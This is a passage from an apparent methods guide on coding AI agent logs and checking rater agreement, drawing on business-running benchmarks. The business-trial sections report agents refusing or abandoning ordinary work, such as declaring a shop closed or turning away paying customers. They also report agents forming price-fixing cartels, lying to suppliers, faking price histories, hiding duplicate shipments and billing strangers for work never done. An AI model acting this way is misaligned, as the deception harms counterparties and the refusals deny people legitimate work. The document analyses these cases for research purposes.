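In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so an error did not by itself make a run fail. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because responses in failed runs counted only if they came before recovery became impossible, which had happened by about step 12 in half of those runs. In successful runs, responses at any step counted.

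*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares two agents' runs with a human's path through each task. One agent recovered from 36% of its departures from that path and completed 38.41% of the tasks, while the other recovered from 31% and completed 36.29%. The paper takes the similar figures as a sign that recovery and success tend to coincide. Two pairs of averages are thin evidence for that, since they don't show whether the runs with recoveries were the ones that succeeded. An agent can also leave the human's path without making a mistake.

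Removing an agent's ability to change its plan gives better evidence. *MobiAgent* (2026) did this with a system for household robot tasks. The full system succeeded in 65.0% of attempts on average, and a version that could only retry its current skill succeeded in 40.0%, so replanning helped in that system. But a separate part of the scaffold decides when to replan, so we can't tell from this result whether the model would have changed course on its own.

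An agent may also be able to recover but not do so. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed computer-use agents off course and checked whether they restored the earlier state. The agents rarely did so unprompted, but when the researchers explicitly told a model to restore that state, its success rate rose more than tenfold. So if an agent fails to undo a mistake, a log reader shouldn't conclude that it was unable to.

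Bang and colleagues also let an agent retry failed tasks from different points. Resuming partway through, for instance one step before the error, worked better than restarting, especially when the agent had only a few tries. An agent that restarts is being persistent, but it may discard work that was still good.

### Memorised recovery routines

An agent that switches suppliers after a failed order may have worked out what would help, or it may be following a routine it learned in training. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides some evidence for routines. It found that coding agents differed in habits such as reading code before editing it, but that each agent kept its habits whether the task was easy or hard. GPT-5 mini may be a partial exception, because it tended to skip reproducing bugs when they were easy.

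The routine may also be in the scaffold. *EMHO* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a robot agent's scaffold after failures. The new rules discouraged moving in a recently blocked direction and favoured turning, backing up or going around. A log from the improved agent would contain sensible detours that the model might not have chosen by itself, so the reader should check the scaffold's instructions before crediting the model.

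An agent can pass some recovery tests by habit. Zhu and colleagues gave nine models tasks with simulated tools that failed in controlled ways. Brief faults affected only the first call, so an agent that always retried once would have recovered from every brief fault it noticed. Permanent faults required another route or a justified stop. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, the models recovered from 81% of brief faults and 38% of permanent ones when the tool returned an error message. When the tool instead returned wrong data in the correct format, such as a negative stock count, they recovered from only about 28% and 18%. These silent faults are a harder test because no error message prompts the usual fix.

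Some of the effect came from the warning itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks with visible brief faults under the standard prompt and 75.5% with the warning.

A small change of wording can also reveal a response that doesn't depend on the cause. In the timeout tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had a valid key for a safe retry and also saw an irrelevant one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key", although the retry rules were the same. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly all 40 times.

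An unusual obstacle or solution makes it less likely that the agent is following a memorised routine. If the agent's fix is the first advice that comes up in an online search for the error message, the fix is probably familiar. A change that fits the cause of the problem makes luck less likely, because most possible changes would not have helped. Shrinking an oversized image fits the cause, but it is the standard fix. Trying to pay for a discontinued mug by bank transfer is more unusual but does not help. Picking up the cup to get the ball is stronger evidence than either, because it is less of a stock response and it works.

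Within a single log, the most useful evidence comes from two obstacles that look alike but have different causes. Suppose the shop agent finds a second supplier after the "discontinued" error, and the new supplier's tool returns "out of stock until 3 p.m. today". If the agent waits until 3 p.m. and orders, it has responded to the cause both times. If it immediately looks for a third supplier, it may just be following a rule to search again after any failed order. Rerunning the agent with a changed obstacle would test this more directly.

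An agent can know many routines and still act strategically if it picks the one it expects to work. If the log contains only one obstacle and the agent responded with a standard fix, the reader can code the response as adaptation but should mark whether it was strategic as undecided.

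## Judging accumulated resources in business-running trials

Money, stock and access to systems help with almost any goal, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent that gathers them over a long run may therefore be choosing its actions for effects that come much later. A shop agent buys blank mugs only because it expects to print and sell them. The best-documented examples come from trials in which agents run a business, many of them conducted by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real shops.

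Accumulated resources are weak evidence of goal-directed strategy when money is itself the score. A high balance then means the agent succeeded, and a balance can rise without the agent's help, as it did with the $48 payment in the first shop log. The evidence is also weak if a simple fixed rule would have gathered as much, or if the agent buys something again because it has forgotten the first purchase.

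To separate these cases, a reader can check whether the agent later uses what it gathers, whether the amount fits the need, and whether the gathering stops when more would no longer help. For stock, the need is easy to calculate. Suppose the shop sells four mugs a day, a delivery takes five days and the agent orders once a week. The mugs it has and the mugs it orders must last until the next order arrives, 12 days later:

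order = 4 × (5 + 7) − mugs in stock − mugs on the way

With 30 mugs in stock and none on the way, the agent should order 18. With 200 in stock it should order none, and an agent that orders 60 anyway is not buying for the effect on sales. But a very short program containing this formula would get every order right, so sensible quantities are stronger evidence against forgetting than against a fixed rule. A change that the rule doesn't cover is more revealing. If the owner announces that the shop will close on Friday, an agent that buys mugs in order to sell them will stop ordering, while the program will keep ordering.

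### The best and the shortest run of one model

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published the first of these trials in February 2025. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and emails wholesalers to order goods, which arrive in storage a few days later. A second agent stands in for a human helper and moves goods into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Runs lasted up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five. The score was the agent's net worth:

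net worth = cash + cash still in the machine + unsold goods at their wholesale price

The models are now history, but the two extreme runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet remain useful for practice.

In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and rate of sale, and which products sold best. It noticed that sales rose at weekends, which a human who played the same game did not notice. In one email it changed an order to 60 cans of Red Bull because money was short, noting that 46 cans were left and that six or seven sold on an average day. At that rate, the 46 cans would last about a week and the 60 new ones about nine days more, so the order size fits demand.

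The same run fails the check on use. When the machine ran low, Sonnet ordered new products instead of moving goods out of storage, and its stock kept growing. Backlund and Petersson saw some mismanagement in this. The score did not reflect it, because stored goods were counted at their purchase price. Although this was the best run of the whole trial, it ended with no more cash than the original $500. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, only one, a different Sonnet run, ended with more.

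Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had received an email with an expected delivery date and assumed that the goods were there on the morning of that date. They arrived later in the day, so the helper reported that it had nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and declared the business closed. It also wrongly thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. When the simulator kept charging $2 a day, the agent reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It then refused to carry on and answered each prompt to continue with a notice that the business no longer existed.

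In its messages, the agent reported having $476 left, which matches the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sold 258 items per run on average and finished with $335. An agent that had given up and sold nothing scored higher than agents that were still trading, because closing early had kept it from making bad purchases. It still had enough money for another order, and the goods from its last order were in storage.

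Other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, then threatened the supplier with legal action and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance.

### When sales stop

Backlund and Petersson also measured how many simulated days passed before an agent stopped selling. Net worth alone doesn't show this, since an agent can cover its expenses from early profits long after it has stopped working.

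| Model | Average net worth | Days until sales stopped | Share of run before sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 82% | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 80% | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 44% | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 73% | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 42% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 13% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 56% | 47 |
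| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 16% | 111 |

The human player was still selling when the session ended on day 67. The share of the run is the better column for comparisons because runs ended after a number of messages, so an agent that did more each day got through fewer days.

The last column helps test whether growing input caused the breakdowns. The scaffold gave each model the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so the input stopped growing at that limit. If growing input caused the breakdowns, sales should stop before the input reaches the limit. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the input reached the limit was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that longer input could not fully explain the breakdowns.

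That correlation is sensitive to one model, rising to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory was full. Averages over five runs also can't show whether an individual run broke down when its memory filled up. The timing is better evidence. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its input had stopped growing, and Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full.

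Sonnet's late breakdowns don't rule out forgetting as the cause, because an agent only begins to lose old messages once its memory is full. More direct evidence against forgetting is that GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, and that most of the breakdowns began when an agent misread a delivery, a recent event that was still in the prompt.

An agent that knows when its run will end may sensibly stop restocking and sell what it has left, so an end to sales doesn't always mean the agent has broken down.

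### Money as the only score

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to this trial, added suppliers that may overcharge or deliver late and customers who may demand refunds. It also removed the reward for hoarding, since the agent is told that it will be judged solely on its bank balance after one simulated year. Unsold goods count for nothing at the end, so the last weeks show whether the agent stops gathering stock when it no longer helps. An agent that still fills its storage in the final days is following a habit or has lost track of the date.

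In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average balance of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. According to Andon Labs, the top models use tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the 2025 trial used them much less after about 120 days.

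These balances are strong evidence of ability. They are weaker evidence of how an agent chose its actions, since it had been told to make money, and repeating a sound routine for a year could also produce a good balance. Steady tool use has the same weakness, because a looping agent also uses its tools steadily. A second trait that Andon Labs identifies in the top models is more informative: they get goods cheaply, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

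### Bargains, cartels and broken truces

A bargaining move only works if the other side responds to it, so it can reveal what the agent expected. Agents in these trials bargain with simulated suppliers and, in a version called the Arena, compete with other agents whose machines stand at the same location.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) includes both counts and quotations, which a reader should treat differently. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same tendency to form cartels, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed a cartel. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more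 than twice as high, so volume alone doesn't explain the difference in coordination attempts.

Other behaviours appear only as quotations. Fable 5 lied to a supplier by claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In another message it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. We know from these messages that the model can act this way, but not how often it does.

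The quotations are still useful for judging strategy, because in some of them the model states the effect it expects. Before proposing one agreement, Fable 5 wrote that collusion was risky "but the payoff could be significant". It then went ahead, so its action matched its stated reason. Despite this strategy, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. It considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it may behave differently with real customers.

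In the July 2026 Arena runs with Claude Opus 5, Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, which cites TechCrunch. A proper comparison would divide each count by the number of agreements that model made, since an agent that makes more deals has more to break.

Сизов (2026) describes the episode for a Ukrainian news site in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched the new price, and Sol complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

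Sol's one-cent cut is better evidence of strategy than any balance. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and took its rival's customers, and the cut would have achieved much less if the others had not first agreed to stay at $2.15. An agent that lowered its prices at random would seldom cut by exactly one cent just after making such a deal. Sol may still have been imitating, because business writing often describes undercutting a rival by a cent. A memorised move would be less likely if, across repeated agreements with different terms, Sol always undercut by just enough to win the customers and left its price alone when no rival was nearby.

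Opus 5 also acted on the kind of plan that Fable 5 had only written down. According to TechFeed, it went into wholesale without being instructed to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Stock that it could not sell at a profit itself thus became useful for controlling its rivals, which comes close to the general argument about resources. But this is a single reported case, as are the invented supplier bids and ignored refunds that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mentions.

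The next generation of models no longer colluded, but Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. That policy is evidence of strategy because the agent wrote it with future shipments in mind. The extra stock alone would not be evidence, since duplicate shipments arrive by luck.

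The test environment may encourage all this. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench for using a language model as the supplier, since the model may reward promises that no real business would accept. A low purchase price can therefore be due as much to a supplier that is easily persuaded as to good bargaining.

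### Buying what the agent already has

In 2026 Andon Labs also put an agent named Mona in charge of a real business, a café the company had leased in Stockholm, with a budget and full authority over operations (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Mona's purchases included 3,000 gloves. Its operators said it had forgotten what it had already ordered.

The number of gloves alone doesn't prove a mistake. If the staff used 25 pairs a day, 3,000 gloves would last 60 days, which is long for a café but not absurd for something cheap that keeps. A log could test the operators' explanation that the agent forgot its earlier orders. If it did, the log should show several orders of ordinary size, each placed after the previous one had dropped out of the agent's context. One large order would instead suggest that the agent misjudged the café's needs or misread the pack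 size. If forgetting was the cause, a stock list in the prompt might prevent the repeat orders.

Restraint can be misleading too. In an earlier trial with a real vending machine in Anthropic's office, the prompt told the agent that storage held about 30 of each product and that its orders should not greatly exceed this (Willison, 2025, *Project Vend*). If that agent ordered 30 cans and stopped, the prompt would explain its restraint.

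A clearer case of pointless buying comes from the simulation in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 20 vending machines and one shared warehouse. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of the products were needed, but others had not sold at all in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of these unsold products, enough to fill ten machines, and the agent ordered 80 more.

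This purchase fails every check on resources. The agent wasn't using the stock, it had far more than it could need, and it kept buying. The mistake barely lowered the score, because AutoVend, like the first Vending-Bench, values unexpired goods at cost. At first, only the storage rent of about 65 yuan a day for the 2,158 units reduced the agent's net assets. The goods themselves would become a loss when they expired.

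Forgetting is only one possible cause. AutoVend's daily report gives a total for the warehouse, and the agent has to look up individual products with a separate query. If it never made that query, it did not know about the 2,158 units, so it could not have forgotten them. If the query result was still in its prompt when it placed the order, the agent was ignoring evidence, as when a looping agent repeats a call it can still see. Shi and colleagues present this run as an illustration and do not count how often such orders occur.

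### What a fixed rule can gather

AutoVend also included a program that used no language model. The program estimated demand from the past 30 days and ordered enough stock to cover it, much like the mug formula, but it also allowed for uneven sales and the cost of storage and spoilage. It restocked the machines once a week, chose products by their past sales and tried small price changes. Every participant started with 40,000 yuan and had 180 simulated days.

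| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 3,950 |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 517 |

Each model's figure is an average over three runs. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, which it did in all three of its runs. The other four models accumulated less than the rule would have, so their profits are not evidence that they were doing anything more flexible than following a formula.

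Their lower profits are not evidence against strategy either, since a strategy can be bad. The logs are more helpful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 let very little stock expire, but its machines stood completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days while suitable products lay in the warehouse. This resembles the run in which its 2025 predecessor reordered while goods sat in storage. Leaving machines empty could have been reasonable, because each visit cost 35 yuan and might not have paid for itself. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake in one run by paying for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. A reader should therefore compare the cost of each visit with the sales it could bring before treating unused stock as neglect.

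How well an agent compares with a rule-based baseline depends on which rule is chosen. In CEO-Bench (June 2026), an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu wrote a rule that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The rule ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the 16 models. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. The other 13 models ended below the starting balance even in their best runs.

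But the researchers tried many settings of the rule and reported the best one, while each model had three runs and could not learn from one to the next. The rule's settings therefore reflect knowledge of this market that an agent had to acquire during a run, at its own expense. AutoVend's rule, which estimates demand during the run, is a fairer comparison.

An agent can also earn less than a rule and still show clearer signs of strategy. Near the end of its best run, Fable 5 wrote a program that forecast its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. In the forecast, weekly spending on operations fell from $35,000 in week 68 to $7,000 in week 72, when the simulation was due to end. Customer support pays off later, through renewals, and the agent planned to cut spending when too little time was left for it to help. CEO-Bench's rule made no such forecasts.

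### Winning by selling nothing

Doing nothing is the simplest fixed rule for running a business, and in December 2026 it would have won a contest between three of the strongest models available.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, each model started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and competed to make the most profit. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, but the agents could not contact strangers to sell to them and had to deliver within 24 hours.

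| Model | Losses of the five businesses | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

Astra won without making a single sale. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds Andon Labs' qualification that the conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

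The pessimism was justified. Judging by its revenue and losses, Fable 5.2 spent about $1,711 and earned back 41 cents of each dollar. All its sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,642, so its businesses would still have lost a little money even if the additional orders had cost nothing to deliver. The 77 hours were hardly enough time to earn back the startup costs.

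A strategy can rest on a guess, so the lack of data doesn't rule one out here. Astra had a strategy if its expectation guided its actions, but not if it would have been cautious anyway and only used the calculation as a justification.

Several facts suggest that Astra was cautious. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help. An agent that had already decided to do nothing would have little need for help, so at least some of these requests suggest that Astra was trying to continue but judged that it couldn't. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. A low opinion of advertising can't explain that, because these customers had already arrived and selling to them would have raised profit. In those episodes, Astra put its reading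 of the rule ahead of the expected gain.

Astra was not consistently inactive either. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and one of its businesses lost $254, more than four of Fable 5.2's five did. Doing nothing from the start would have cost nothing and beaten Astra's result by $89 per business. If Astra decided to stop, it did so after spending some of the money, and the logs could establish when. A calculation that uses the results of Astra's first advertisements, made before it stopped spending, would be good evidence that it chose inaction, whereas one that first appears after the spending stopped would look more like an excuse.

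Fable 5.2's activity is no clearer a sign of strategy. It spent about $155 for each of its 11 sales and took in about $63 per sale. If it had those figures and kept paying for the same advertisements, it was persisting with a method that lost money, though an agent might reasonably spend more at first to find out which products sell. Its funeral-programme business took in $338 from two customers but lost $503.

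Earlier trials include examples of less deliberate inaction. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did not sell more. It appeared to get stuck waiting for the next day, although waiting could not earn anything. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. One agent that stayed busy, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Counting those invoices as resources would make it look like the most successful of the seven.

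CEO-Bench has inactive agents at both ends of the ranking. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. Claude Opus 4.7 started cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash early on, and ended with $70,620 of its original $1 million. Sol had first built a large business and could rely on the proceeds, whereas Opus 4.7 was running out of money. Waiting made sense for Opus 4.7 only as long as it expected every alternative to be worse, and its falling balance was a reason to check whether they were.

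The scaffold can also make an agent passive. When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu moved Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from their own simple scaffold to two widely used coding tools, the agents did far less on each simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspected that the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this. MMM-Bench ran all its businesses on one platform, which makes the three models easier to compare, but we can't tell from its results how restrained Astra would be on another.

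Astra's run therefore needs several codes. It turned away customers out of caution, or more exactly because it was obeying a delivery rule it had misread. Its low spending on advertising may have been a strategy, but deciding that requires comparing the date of the calculation with the dates of the payments. An agent that crashed in the first minute would have come out ahead, so Astra's first place in the ranking doesn't help classify either behavior.

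## Writing a coding scheme and checking that raters agree

Astra's run needed several codes, and another reader might have chosen different ones. This matters little when debugging a single run, but reporting how often an agent loops, or whether one model adapts more than another, requires written rules that different people can apply to the same log with the same result. A coding scheme is a set of categories with such rules, and raters are the people or programs that apply it.

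Two guidelines from 2026 cover this work. Dubois and colleagues divide it into seven steps, and Kirgis and colleagues give four principles. Both follow much the same order: fix the purpose, confirm that the log is complete, read a sample, define the categories, build scanners, validate them on held-out cases (ones not used to develop the rules), and only then count.

### Purpose and missing information

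The purpose of a coding scheme determines which mistakes matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete a database. Such deletions are rare and a person can quickly check each alarm, so the search should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. If the purpose is to compare how often two models loop, false alarms distort the result as much as misses do.

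The log also has to contain what the agent saw. The benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold adds prompts and tools, and the company behind the model may add instructions, so reconstructing the full input can be difficult. Suppose hidden instructions in the scaffold require a policy check before any change to the shop, so the shop agent opens the returns policy before every price change. A reader who has only the owner's message would probably call this aimless.

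Missing tool output can be just as misleading. If a log records the agent's calls but not their results, opening the same tracking page three times looks like looping, even if the page changed from "packed" to "shipped" to "delivered".

Sometimes the environment is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as customer-service staff, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. An agent that kept retrying this upgrade might look stuck even though the problem was the broken tool. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

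### Reading before defining

Dubois and colleagues advise reading some logs in full before writing any categories. The sample should include long and short runs, passes and failures, runs that hit a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. Reading about five turns on either side of a particular event can be more useful than reading the whole log.

In their own example, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. Some were refusing the work, so the researchers searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found only a few cases, because models also phrased refusals in other ways. After more reading, the researchers wrote four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

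Kirgis and colleagues compare this process to a funnel that starts with a general question and ends with conditions a rater can check one at a time. In the τ-Bench work, the general question was whether a failed run was the agent's fault. Under the final rubric, a rater could blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the written policy, had reasonably done what the customer asked, and had failed because of a problem such as an answer key that contradicted the policy. "Was the agent being strategic?" is also too general for a rater to answer directly.

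### A codebook for episodes

The codebook below combines these guidelines with the distinctions between strategy, looping and drift from the earlier sections. It is not an established instrument, and nobody has yet measured how well raters agree when they use it.

| Code | Include the episode if | Exclude it if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed adaptation | After an obstacle, the agent changes its means to suit the cause and keeps its goal. | The change doesn't address the cause, or a scaffold rule forced it. | It shrinks an image that the shop rejected as too large. |
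| Reasonable retry | The agent repeats an action and has a reason to expect a different result. | The error is permanent, or a clearly better route is available. | It waits after "server busy", then sends the command again. |
| Looping | The agent repeats an action, exactly or in effect, gets what it already had and comes no nearer to its goal. | Something had changed that could have produced a new result. | It publishes the same oversized image again. |
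| Churn | The agent adds, rewords or reorders tasks without carrying them out. | New information justified the change, or the scaffold required it. | It renames "Publish mug" to "Launch mug". |
| Aimless activity | The actions vary but have no discernible bearing on the goal. | The agent was gathering information that could have changed a decision. | It redesigns a newsletter it has already sent. |
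| Blocked by the environment | A fault outside the agent stops its work, and it has no other route. | The agent had another route and ignored it. | The only publishing tool rejects every valid request. |
| Undetermined | The log lacks essential information, or two explanations fit equally well. | One code clearly fits, even if finding it took effort. | It opens a run by checking the balance. |

Most first attempts and routine steps will be undetermined, so a smooth run without obstacles may have few informative codes, however well it ends.

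Some episodes fit none of the seven codes, such as the attempt to pay for a discontinued mug by bank transfer. Dubois and colleagues recommend putting such cases in an "other" category with an explanation. If many misdirected repairs end up there, they should get their own code.

Raters also need a rule for episodes that fit two codes. For example, an agent trying to put a mug on sale may send 40 identical requests to a broken publishing tool. "Blocked by the environment" explains why the mug isn't on sale, and "looping" describes the requests the agent sent after it had good evidence that the tool was broken. The rater should start a new episode when the agent has that evidence and code the two stretches separately.

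For informed adaptation, the rater should also note whether anything in the log rules out a memorised fix.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual test of a coding scheme is to have two people apply it independently. One person should first divide the logs into episodes, because otherwise the raters may be labelling different stretches. Suppose two raters then label 100 episodes as strategic or not strategic:

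| | Rater B: strategic | Rater B: not strategic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: strategic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: not strategic | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 of the 100 episodes, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. Each rater called 30% of the episodes strategic. If they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "strategic" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of episodes and "not strategic" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total agreement of 58%.

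Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed 22 percentage points more often than chance would predict, out of a possible 42. Most of their agreement was on the more common label. Of the 30 episodes that one rater called strategic, the other agreed on only 20.

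The same 80% can produce very different kappas, depending on how common the label is:

| Both say strategic | Both say not strategic | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 78 | 20 | 80% | 0.05 |

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, had people label 100 runs three times. The three sets of labels agreed 89.3% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.782. About 44% of those runs had passed, so both labels were common. In the same test, a model that judged the simulated users agreed with a human 77% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.142 because the human had passed 90 of the 100 runs.

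*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) had two language models judge 360 runs. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a run contained wrong reasoning, with a kappa of 0.17. If they used the label equally often, these figures imply that each applied it to roughly 50 runs but that both applied it to only about 14, so a set of examples picked out by one judge would differ largely from a set picked out by the other.

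Kappa can even be negative when a label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared Gemini 3 Flash as a judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations in reading files but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper explains that when almost no cases contain a violation, a few disagreements can push kappa below zero. That is no reason to trust the judge on those labels, because if almost all the agreement is about runs with no violation, we have little evidence that the judge can find one. Researchers should publish the full table of counts, since neither percentage agreement nor kappa can replace it.

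### Improving agreement

Low agreement often comes from the rules rather than careless raters. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), first-round kappas were only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and raters interpreted the finer failure types differently. Raters should discuss such cases, write their decisions into the rules, and test the revised rules on new episodes.

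Finer categories are usually harder to apply. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators scored 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones on a measure of label overlap. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in kappa in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, from 0.87 for broad types of action to 0.72 for finer ones. But their two raters coded only 20 sentences of researchers' descriptions of agents. Raw logs are messier, so agreement on them could well be lower.

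How researchers obtained a high agreement figure also matters. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs and revised the categories over five rounds until kappa reached 0.85. After so much discussion, raters may share habits that aren't in the written rules. It would be a harder test to have a newcomer label runs using only the codebook.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software outages, reports 97.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 for one of its tasks. The two reviewers accepted or rejected existing annotations. A reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves, so these figures don't measure independent coding. The researchers used a stricter test for their failure codes, in which two of them independently recoded 154 runs where the agent had blamed the wrong component. They chose exactly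 the same codes for 144 of the runs.

Two raters can agree perfectly on a code and still be wrong, for example if both assume that longer reasoning means better planning.

### MAST and its applications

The best-known coding scheme for agent failures is MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems of several cooperating agents. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label incidents in their data, group the labels into categories, and stop when more data produce no new categories. They analysed more than 150 logs by hand and identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped into system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result.

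Three annotators independently labelled 15 logs and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but 15 logs are too few to test 14 failure types thoroughly, since the rarer types would appear only once or twice, if at all. The researchers also built an automated rater and used it to label over 1,600 logs from seven agent frameworks. It was 94% accurate against expert labels, with a kappa of 0.77.

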